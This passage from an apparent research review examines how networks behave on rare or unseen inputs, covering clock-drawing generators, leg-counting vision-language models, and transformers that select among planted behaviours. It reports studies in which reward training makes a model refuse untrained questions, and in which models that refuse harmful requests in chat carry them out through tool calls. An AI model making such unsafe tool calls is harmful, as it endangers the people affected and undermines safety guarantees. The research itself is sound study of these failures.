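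*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading correlations from real images and tested 15 vision-language models on them. The best model answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The collection started from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong, so it is harder than a typical sample. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of many such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and seemed to help with correlations outside the fine-tuning data too.

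Models can now do well on Waterbirds without any mismatched training images, if their designers know that the background is the proxy. Roder and Schweighofer marked the bird's position in 287 images and trained a small network to separate birds from backgrounds. They then pasted the birds onto other backgrounds to create the missing combinations, and worst-group accuracy reached about 92%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also reports more than 90%, after extra training made the features of CLIP and a similar model less sensitive to backgrounds.

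Results without such help vary widely. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) trained new last layers on the features of four pretrained networks, using Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, and robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%. The study left out 33 of its 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy was especially low for their method, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

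The choice of rare examples can matter as much as their number. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained classifiers on small subsets of Waterbirds. A random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and one with a larger share of mismatched images gave 63.7%. In subsets with the same group proportions as the latter, choosing easy images gave 64.0%, but choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which cancelled the benefit of the extra mismatched images.

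## Image generators that draw every clock at ten past ten

In the bird experiments, the researchers knew how often each kind of bird appeared on each background. Users of a commercial image generator know much less about its training data, but they can still see patterns in its output. A well-known example is that image generators often draw clocks at 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements, even when users ask for another time.

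### Three clocks and four requests

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 image generators on one commercial platform in October 2026. Each image had to contain three identical clocks in a row, which were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. The target times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in an order that changed from round to round. The description of the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time varied:

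- no time at all
- the three times in digits
- the position of each hand in words, such as an hour hand "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3"
- the same words, plus a plain drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places

All 52 generators received the first request. The 20 current models also received the other requests, though two of them could not accept a drawing. Each current model produced nine images per request.

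Two AI models then read the hands in every image without access to the generator's name, the request or the target times. Their readings agreed for 96% of the clocks, and a third AI model or Cazzaniga settled the rest. A clock counted as correct if its minute hand was within 5 minutes of the target and its hour hand within 0.6 hours. An image counted as correct only if all three of its clocks did.

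With no time requested, 67% of the images from the 52 generators had all three clocks at 10:10. The 20 current models gave these results:

| Request | All three times correct | All three clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | (no target) | 69% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

The last row covers only the 18 models that accepted a drawing. Those 18 got 38% right with digits and 33% with words, so the drawing roughly doubled their accuracy. Twelve of the models also ran on a second platform, where they scored 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing.

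Drawing 10:10 is a mistake only when the prompt gives another time, and it accounts for just part of the errors. With digits, 309 of the 540 individual clocks were wrong, and 136 of those showed 10:10. Others had their hands swapped or showed an unrelated time. One model, Ideogram 4.5, rarely drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but none of its nine images with digits was correct.

### What the drawing reveals

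A generator that draws 10:10 instead of 2:35 may be unable to draw the hands at the right angles, or it may be able to but default to 10:10. The drawing helps distinguish the two. MAI Image 2.5 put every clock at 10:10 under the first three requests, then got all nine images right with the drawing, so it could draw the hands at those angles in a realistic scene and had earlier defaulted to 10:10.

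To follow a request in digits, a generator has to work out where the hands belong and then draw them there. The drawing already supplies the positions, so success with it doesn't show that the model can turn "2:35" into two angles. The description in words also gave the positions, but it worked no better than the digits, which suggests that many models have trouble turning text into geometry even when the text describes the geometry explicitly. In a pilot run, six images had the requested time printed on the dial, for example in a date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10.

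Cazzaniga also notes that some models copied the plain look of the drawing. A simpler dial may be easier to draw or to read, and the experiment didn't measure how much of the gain came from this.

Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Flux.2 Max did not follow any of the requested times from text alone, and got only three of nine images right with the drawing. Krea 2 got none right under any request, so it showed no sign of a hidden ability.

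### Replacing the time with angles

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, measured the same habit in several generators. They requested many different times and counted how many of the readable clocks showed 10:10:

| Generator | Images | Readable clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 33.7% |
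| Flux.1 | 1,000 | 26.2% |
| Flux.2 | 1,000 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 100 | 47.0% |

In a separate test of four older models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6° of the requested time. The minute hand moves 6° each minute, so this standard is much stricter than Cazzaniga's.

The researchers then replaced the written time with the angles of the two hands. For hour h and minute m, measured clockwise from 12,

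θ_hour = 2π × ((h mod 12) + m/60) / 12

θ_minute = 2π × m/60

At 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand at 210°. A plain number is an awkward way to represent an angle, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but look far apart. The method therefore represents each angle by the pair

(sin θ, cos θ)

which is a point on a circle. The minute hand at 210° becomes (−0.5, −0.87), and nearby directions always have nearby values.

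A small network turned the four resulting numbers into two artificial "words", one for each hand, which replaced the written time in the prompt. In most training steps, the researchers limited the part of the image each word could affect, either to the matching hand or to the whole clock. A second stage of training discouraged the model from swapping the hands. After training, the model received only the prompt and the angles.

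They applied this to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old model, using 10,406 clock images. Accuracy rose from below 1% to between 63% and 78%, depending on which of three automatic readers judged the clocks. People who read a sample of the clocks put accuracy at 75%.

Fine-tuning the same model with the times written as text left accuracy below 1%. The model didn't learn to follow written times even though its training images covered 712 of the 720 times a dial can show. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, and more extensive training might have done better. Using angles was not enough by itself either, since accuracy was only about 10% without the limits on where each artificial word could act, and below 1% when the network received plain angles instead of sines and cosines.

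As in Xu and colleagues' gravity experiment, the designers knew what form the answer took and supplied the difficult part as an input.

Güzelant and colleagues used the same method to draw a requested fraction of a round object, such as a pizza. Existing generators tended to draw the whole pizza or a conventional slice, and only about 20% of their images came within 0.1 of the requested fraction. This method reached 89.5%, and 84.9% for fractions absent from its training images. The 84.9% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can fill gaps in its training data, because the training angles were only 5° apart and 0.1 of a circle is 36°. A model that copied the nearest training angle would also have come within 0.1.

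### How common is 10:10 in the training data?

The usual explanation is that most clocks in the training photographs show 10:10. Cazzaniga describes this as plausible but untested, and neither study counted the clocks in those photographs. Güzelant and colleagues counted only the clocks in their own fine-tuning images, where 10:10 was less common than the average time. That count cannot explain what other generators had learned earlier from different images.

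The 69% in the first table is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the clocks in the training data showed 10:10. If the share was about 70%, the current models reproduced it quite accurately, but if it was 20%, they greatly exaggerated it. We also don't know how rare the other times were. They probably did appear in the training data, which would make this a case of few examples rather than none.

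### Full wine glasses and four-eared rabbits

Cazzaniga mentions wine glasses as another well-known case where written instructions sometimes fail to change a generator's default. Generators tend to draw the glass partly full even when the user asks for wine up to the brim. The clock study did not test wine glasses, and the example is an anecdote, with no measurement of how often generators fail or how common full glasses are in any training set.

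There is better evidence for other unusual objects. In July 2025, Davis repeated 17 requests that he had given ChatGPT in November 2024 (*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, 2025). ChatGPT had three attempts at each, and Davis described what was wrong after each failed attempt. In 2024 it failed on 11 of the 17. In 2025 it failed on four of those 11 and on one new request.

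ChatGPT, which had failed to draw a rabbit with four ears in 2024, now drew one correctly at the first attempt. It also drew a violin without a bridge at the first attempt, although all three of its 2024 violins had one. It still failed on an aeroplane with eagle's wings, which kept its ordinary wings as well. The other failures had more to do with how objects work than with their usual appearance. ChatGPT drew a bicycle chain that didn't form a loop, had trouble showing both pedals, and drew a cup full of coffee despite the holes in its sides. The test was small and Davis judged the images himself, but the improvement is fairly clear because the requests were the same.

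### Five-legged pumas

Image generators can now draw animals that other AI models misread. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used one to add an extra leg to pictures of 91 birds and mammals, then tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They also tested the models on altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, as well as grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

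The five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions about the altered ones, such as whether a five-legged puma was an animal with four legs. Average accuracy across all seven types fell to 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The models did even worse at counting, giving the right number for 17% of the altered images overall and for only 2% of the animals. For the animals, 94% of the answers were the usual number of legs.

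### Poor eyesight or the usual answer?

A model that cannot detect the fifth leg will also answer "four", so the wrong answers alone don't show that the model relied on what it had learned about pumas. Vo and colleagues ran several more tests to separate the two explanations.

Tripling the images' width and height raised average accuracy only from 15% to 18%. People counted the altered animals' legs correctly 94% of the time after seeing a picture for two seconds, and half the time after seeing it for a fifth of a second.

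The researchers then looked inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small model that passes an image network's output to a language model. They trained a simple classifier on the image network's output to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95% of the time. A similar classifier on the language model's last layer was right 89% of the time. The complete model scored 50%, because it almost always answered "four". It therefore contained the information needed to answer correctly but did not use it.

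This doesn't rule out poor counting as a second cause. LLaVA-OneVision was right only 66% of the time when telling four plain rectangles from five, even though rectangles have no usual number. The classifiers had also trained on thousands of examples of the same distinction they were tested on.

Removing the background gave more direct evidence that familiar surroundings trigger the usual answer. Across the seven types of image, it raised the five models' accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

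Telling the models to rely only on the image improved accuracy by just 2 points. Examples helped one model much more than another:

| Help with counting legs | GPT-4.1, correct | o4-mini, correct | o4-mini, usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Two labelled examples | 25% | 2% | 81% |
| Examples, stronger labels and a hint | 61% | 8% | 13% |

One example animal had four legs and the other had five. The hint said that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. With the examples and the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual answer but still miscounted, so it also had a weakness in counting that its default answer had obscured. GPT-4.1 improved a great deal, though some of its correct answers may have been informed guesses, because every altered mammal had five legs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*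 (2026) makes the same distinction between a strong default and a missing ability, using images such as a pink tiger and a one-legged dog.

Training a model to locate objects was more effective. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters and marks each object before counting, answered correctly for 74% of the altered animals.

The grids show that a default doesn't have to come from training data. The researchers invented the patterns in the grids, so the models could not have memorised them. Yet the models identified the odd cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

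### Newer vision-language models

The 2025 results no longer describe the best models. Later scores on the same set of images appear in Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and in the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), both from the Chinese company ByteDance:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0% |
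| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% |

Small differences between these scores and the earlier ones mean little. ByteDance lists 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, while Vo and colleagues measured 16%. But the rise to 77% is far too large to come from differences in testing.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 new pairs of images. Each pair showed a subject once with its usual number of parts and once with a different number, such as a car with four wheels and then with six. Most of the numbers were small, to keep the counting easy. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The best model on altered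 images, Gemma 4 31B, reached 64.6%.

Models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors. They gave it more often when the researchers had removed a part (about 65% of answers) than when the researchers had added one (22% to 36%). A missing leg adds nothing to the image for a model to detect, so the model may be more likely to default to the usual number.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts. These gains are much smaller than the one from removing backgrounds in the 2025 study, perhaps because an unblurred leg or feather still reveals the animal.

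In the main test, the models answered without reasoning first. When four of them were allowed to reason, their average accuracy rose by only 3.8 points. These scores don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

The size of the problem also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93% of ordinary images and 15% of altered ones, and nearly all its wrong answers on the altered images were the usual number. But on industrial images, it answered 85% of the questions correctly for the altered versions and 73% for the unaltered ones.

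## Transformers that choose among trained behaviours

LLaVA-OneVision contained the information needed to tell a five-legged animal from a four-legged one, but it almost always answered "four". Language models can also learn several behaviours in training and show only one of them for a given input. Small transformers that predict numbers are useful for studying this, because researchers know exactly which functions the training data covered and can calculate the right answer for any other function.

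### Learning from examples in the input

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with translation. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model can continue with "dog".

A model could do this by learning the task from the examples or by recognising a task it already knows. To study the difference, Garg and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of the form

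x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x

where the transformer had to predict f(x). In the simplest version, f(x) = w · x, and both x and w were lists of 20 random numbers. Each sequence used a new w, which the transformer had to work out from the examples.

Twenty exact examples are enough to determine the 20 numbers in w, so least squares, the standard method for such problems, then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It can't have achieved this by recalling a similar w from training, because even the best match among the 32 million in the training data would have given an error of about 0.2. The transformer had therefore learned a fairly general method for linear functions.

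### Choosing between two families

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained similar transformers on mixtures of two families of functions. Each training sequence came from family F with probability p and otherwise from family G.

One training mixture combined dense linear functions, which use all 20 input numbers, with sparse ones, which use only two. Recognising the family helps because 16 examples cannot determine 20 unknown coefficients but may be enough to find two. After 16 examples, a transformer trained on both families predicted each about as well as a transformer trained on that family alone. Transformers trained on only one family did badly on the other, even though both are linear.

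When a function used about four of the input numbers, the mixed transformer's predictions differed from those of both specialised transformers. This suggested that it might be able to combine what it had learned about each family. To test the idea, Yadlowsky and colleagues turned to two families with less in common, straight lines and waves of a single input:

line: f(x) = βx

wave: f(x) = β cos(2πωx)

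Here β is a random number and ω is the wave's frequency, which averaged 1 in training. The researchers kept the examples fixed and varied the last input to plot the whole curve the transformer had inferred. The transformer inferred a straight line from points on a line and a matching wave from points on a wave.

The model also handled fairly uncommon frequencies well, and its predictions became inaccurate only as the frequencies became extremely rare. Frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 made up less than one in ten million of the training functions.

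### A blend of a line and a wave

The transformer failed when the examples came from a weighted average of a line and a wave. For example, averaging the line 2x and the wave 2 cos(2πx) gives

y = ½(2x) + ½(2 cos(2πx)) = x + cos(2πx)

| x | Line part, x | Wave part, cos(2πx) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither family fits these points, because every line in the training data passes through zero at x = 0 and every wave has the same height at −1 and 1. But the points are enough to separate the two parts, since changing the sign of x reverses the line and leaves the wave unchanged. Half the difference between the heights at 1 and −1 gives the line part, (2 − 0)/2 = 1, and half their sum gives the wave part, (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

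The transformer drew a reasonable curve from a familiar family only when that family dominated the blend. When both families contributed substantially, its curve was erratic, had no basis in the examples and didn't match anything recognisable from training.

The rule "every sequence comes from a single family" fit all the training data, so nothing in the data showed that functions could be added together. A blend is the kind of distinguishing example that would contradict this rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested what happens when training includes one kind of blend. They trained two transformers on equal amounts of data, including multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The fifth family was sin 3x for one and blends of sin x and sin 2x for the other.

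| Test function | Squared error, no blends in training | Squared error, one kind of blend in training |
|---|---|---|
| sin x with cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| sin 2x with cos 2x | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 |
| sin x with cos x | 0.002 | 0.003 |

These errors are averages after 31 to 40 examples. Training on one kind of blend was enough for the transformer to handle most of the others. But the blends were one of only five training families, so the experiment doesn't show that a small number of blended sequences would be enough.

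Multiplying the waves was harder. A transformer trained on no products had an error of 0.023 on the product of sin x and cos 2x, and one trained on one kind of product had an error of 0.008. Neither had trained on that particular product. Training on four kinds of product, with the same total number of sequences, reduced the error to 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3, a pretrained language model, to apply one function to the output of another. The model learned new combinations from examples only if its fine-tuning data had included some combinations.

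The benefit was smaller on a practical task in which Llama 2 had to call software tools. Accuracy on new combinations of tools was 24% after training on single-tool requests and 29% after training on requests that needed several tools. These figures rose to 26% and 32% when the input included examples of requests with several tools.

### How many training tasks are enough

A transformer can also predict linear functions by storing the training tasks and finding the ones that fit the examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many different tasks a transformer must train on before it learns the general method instead.

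Each task was a list w of eight random numbers, and the outputs included random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. If the only possible tasks are the training tasks w₁ to w_M, the best estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

A training task that fits the examples closely receives almost all the weight. If w can be any list of numbers drawn from the same bell curves, the best estimate is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise:

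ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the example inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

The stored-task formula and ridge regression can give quite different answers from the same examples. Suppose there is one input, the training tasks are lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and a new line has a slope of 2.5. After sixteen examples at x = 1, all with y = 2.5, the stored-task formula gives a slope of 3.00, the nearest slope in training, while ridge regression gives 40/16.25 = 2.46.

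With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the stored-task formula, excellent on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually improved on new ones, and by 32,768 tasks it predicted them about as well as ridge regression.

The effect of further training on the same tasks reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More sequences moved the transformer towards the stored-task formula below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it. The move towards ridge regression is surprising because the stored-task formula would still have had a lower training loss. The transformer generalised because it did not fully minimise its loss, which makes this a clear case of helpful inductive bias.

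The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at 8 numbers to 2¹⁶ at 32. Covering the space of possible tasks would take exponentially more tasks. A smaller transformer had a threshold of 2,048 to 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold, though it made the predictions worse. Both effects are consistent with the Waterbirds research, in which larger networks relied more on memorising.

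Below its threshold, the smaller transformer first moved towards ridge regression, then moved away as it fitted the individual training tasks more closely. Training it four times as long did not move the threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar diversity threshold, above which a transformer would learn the general solution and never go on to memorise the training tasks.

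The training tasks in these experiments came from the whole range of possible tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left out part of the range. Each of their tasks was a direction in ten dimensions, and all the training tasks lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was no more than about 120°, the transformers did well within the trained region and worse outside it. When it was larger, they did about equally well on every task, including those almost directly opposite the fixed direction.

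In ten dimensions, training within 120° of a given direction leaves out only about 6% of all directions. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°, which leaves out less than 1%. Still, at 120° the most distant tasks were 60° from any training task, and an ideal version of the stored-task method would have returned the nearest trained direction. Transformers trained within only 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions, already generalised a little beyond that region.

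Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, training 480 transformers in all. Transformers trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region could solve new tasks in that region, but only those trained on many tasks from a wide region could solve tasks everywhere.

### Two planted response patterns

In the experiments so far, the examples in the input determined which behaviour was right. Further training can also change which behaviour a model shows, even on inputs that were not part of that training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

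They took multiple-choice questions from a standard test, ARC-Easy, and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each one. The questions in the two sets were identical. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on two response patterns:

| Pattern | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am Alice" | Correct answer | Refusal |
| "I am Bob" | Refusal | Correct answer |

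The 1,500 fine-tuning examples were split equally among the cells of the table. After fine-tuning, the model began its response as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time, whatever the label.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all labelled A. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, whatever name it gave. Accuracy on set A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while accuracy on set B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on set B instead had the opposite effect.

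The model could still answer the questions, but it had learned to respond as Alice every time, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which a model remains capable but does the wrong thing. Here, though, training made performance outside the training range much worse, whereas the CoinRun agent never learned to look for the coin.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture of N patterns:

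π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

where πᵢ(y | x) is the probability that pattern i gives response y to prompt x, and the weights wᵢ sum to one. They assume that training changes only the weights, which softmax calculates from adjustable scores ηᵢ.

If pattern i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training questions, and the whole mixture earns R = Σ wⱼrⱼ, gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

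dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 on set A and Bob earns 0. With equal weights, R is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The researchers prove that the weight of every pattern that earns less than the highest reward approaches zero. If several patterns tie for the highest reward, the ratio of a more common pattern's weight to a less common one's keeps growing.

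Under this formula, doubling Alice's weight should double the accuracy on set A, but the measured rise was smaller. The researchers attribute this to their test, which always took the model's most likely next word. They think this exaggerated small imbalances in the starting mixture. When they sampled words at random in preliminary runs, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

They did not test whether including a few questions from set B would have prevented the collapse. According to the formula, it would not have. If 10% of the training questions came from set B, Alice would earn 0.54 and Bob 0.06, so Alice would still take over. A real network could avoid this by learning to respond as Alice to one label and as Bob to the other. The formula doesn't allow that because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

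Accuracy on the untrained set also fell to zero in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The result did not depend on the labels and names either. Accuracy fell to zero again when the two sets were unlabelled questions of two different kinds, from ARC-Easy and a reading test.

In another version, the patterns had no names, but one used English reasoning and the other used Chinese. Rewarding correct answers on set B, regardless of language, raised the share of set A responses with Chinese reasoning from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on set A fell from 55% to 11%.

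### Six sets and four years

A larger version had six labels, A to F, and a pattern for every choice of three labels to answer, which makes

C(6, 3) = 20

patterns. Reward training on sets A, D and F selected the one pattern that answered all three. Accuracy on those sets rose to about 60%, and accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero.

In the version with years, questions were labelled from 2024 to 2027. The model could follow one of three patterns, answering questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refusing later ones. After fine-tuning, 78% of its responses followed the 2024 cutoff. After reward training on questions labelled 2025, 81% followed the 2025 cutoff, and after a further round on 2026, 96% followed the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

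In the first round, the 2025-cutoff and 2026-cutoff patterns tied because both involve answering questions labelled 2025. Training amplified the 2025 pattern because it made up 15% of the fine-tuning data and the 2026 pattern only 5%, although the 2026 pattern would have covered an extra year.

The researchers wanted to illustrate a weakness of regularly training a model on recent tasks to keep it up to date. Each round of training could correct the latest year and leave the next one wrong. But their model could not have learned to answer 2027 just by selecting among its patterns, because none of them gave that answer.

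The researchers planted all of these patterns, including the refusals, so the experiments show what reward training can do to a model that already contains them. The experiments give no evidence about how often ordinary training creates such patterns, and Barzdukas and colleagues present the results only as proof that such failures are possible.

### From chat to tools

*RL creates split personas*, a 2026 blog post, argues that something similar happens without anyone planting a behaviour. It proposes that enough reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt, in each context, whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward there. A persona here includes tendencies, such as cheating, and beliefs about the situation. The post offers this as a way to think about existing observations, presents no new experiments and calls the idea "far from being proven".

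Such a split might appear between chat and agent tasks. A language model acts as an agent when it can call tools, such as a function that transfers money. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals of harmful requests in chat, so a model might refuse a request there but carry it out when it has tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Half were harmful and half harmless. Each request came in three forms: ordinary chat, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure to comply. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or skipping a required approval. The main measure was

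D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Because D counts only requests that the model refused in chat, a model can't get a high score simply by rarely refusing. Without the extra pressure, D ranged from 10% to 52% across five models. Adding safety reminders to the instructions lowered it but did not remove the gap:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | D, neutral instructions | D, safety reminders |
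|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's low score is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so part of the gap may come from how they differed in wording from the chat versions, rather than from the tools themselves. False alarms explain little of the gap, since the program flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless requests. All five models have downloadable weights and are well behind the best models of late 2026, to which the percentages may not apply. Cartagena and Teixeira had found the same kind of gap earlier in 2026, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

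To look for a cause, the researchers compared each model's internal values for harmful and harmless chat prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal:

r = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts), scaled to length 1

In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. In random pairs of one unsafe and one safe run, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

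Restoring the refusal signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe tool calls, and less than half in most models. When it worked, the model usually stopped calling tools instead of making a safer call. Raising the signal enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also stopped harmless tool use or degraded the output. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the unsafe behaviour.

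These results show that refusing in chat does not reliably carry over to tool use. The models may not contain two separate patterns like Alice and Bob, because a single behaviour that depends on how harmful a request appears could produce the same gap if requests look less harmful when they involve tools. The study used finished models, so the researchers could not vary the share of agent tasks in the safety training.

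*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) changed the models' training. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. The requests are legitimate, but carrying them out carelessly can cause harm. Four models that had already gone through safety training all scored poorly, but safety training on agent tasks then made them much safer.

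The researchers next trained the same models to be more helpful. They expected this to undo the improvement, but 84% of it remained. In the Alice and Bob experiment, by contrast, rewarding one set of questions eliminated performance on the other. The results may differ because Alice's success on set A always came with a refusal on set B, whereas a model can become more helpful without becoming much less safe.

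Safety training can also carry over from one set of tools to another. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) built several defences against harmful requests using only 55 file-system tasks, then tested them unchanged on eight other types of tool, including databases, online shops and a code-hosting service. Attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. One defence, MAGE, reduced this to between 16% and 34%, and the paper's own method, ReDiR, did better in nearly every combination of model and tool. Some defences trained the model and others gave it a store of safety experience, so the improvement did not always come from a change in the weights.

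## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases compare as follows:

| Case | Missing or rare | What the network did there | What counted as near | What added examples changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-input network fitted to x² | Inputs in the middle and beyond the edge | Continued the last slope beyond the edge; many outputs were possible in the middle | Distance along the line | One point in the middle fixed the output there and narrowed the range around it |
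| Image classifiers | Unfamiliar kinds of image | Drifted towards the average answer | Features in the directions the weights amplify | Retraining the last layer on missing kinds of animal and object recovered part of the lost accuracy |
| Video generator | Middle speeds | Moved balls at speeds closer to the trained ones | Colour most, then size, speed and shape | Covering more speeds helped, even with the same number of videos |
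| Weather model | Strong tropical cyclones | Forecast storms that stopped deepening too early | Storms that develop in similar ways, even in another ocean | Strong storms in one ocean partly restored forecasts in another |
| Game agents | Levels that break the usual pattern | Skilfully followed a proxy, such as going right | Position, colour or shape, depending on the game | Exceptions in about 1% to 10% of levels largely corrected the failure |
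| Bird classifiers | Birds on the wrong background | Often labelled the bird by its background | A matching background | 240 mismatched images helped, but balanced training helped much more |
| Image generators | Probably clocks at times other than 10:10 | Often drew 10:10 | Unknown | Thousands of clock images helped when angles replaced the written times |
| Transformers | Blends of two families of functions; questions left out of reward training | Drew erratic curves for the blends; refused the unrewarded questions | The family that fitted the examples, or the pattern that earned the reward | Training on one kind of wave blend was enough for most others |

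### What favours each fallback

A network with few inputs, an unbounded numerical output and nothing that limits the size of its signal usually continues the nearest trend. A single normalisation layer can prevent this, and Ziomek and colleagues found that the layer's position in the network hardly mattered. Networks of sigmoid units level off even without normalisation. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that the output of these networks, and of networks of the similar tanh units, approaches a constant exponentially fast as a single input grows.

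That constant can differ from the average answer. The drift towards the average appeared in networks with many inputs when unfamiliar images weakened the signal, and it usually increased with distance from the training data.

The video generator also received pixels, but it produced speeds close to the trained ones rather than an average. Its training method may explain this. A diffusion model learns to generate plausible samples, and when the training speeds were all near 1 or 4, a ball moving at 2.5 was unlike anything in the training set. The experiments did not test this explanation. The width of the gap also mattered, since the network produced correct speeds when the gap was narrow.

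Distance from the training data matters much less when a network has learned a proxy rule. A game level with the coin in the middle looks almost the same as a training level, yet the agent ran past the coin. A network is likely to learn a proxy when a simple rule fits nearly all the training data and the rule's mistakes add little to the average loss.

A network can select the wrong behaviour only if it has also learned the right one, and a small intervention that corrects the output can show that it has. Supplying a drawing of the hands corrected some clock generators, and training a new last layer corrected most of the bird classifiers' errors on the rare groups.

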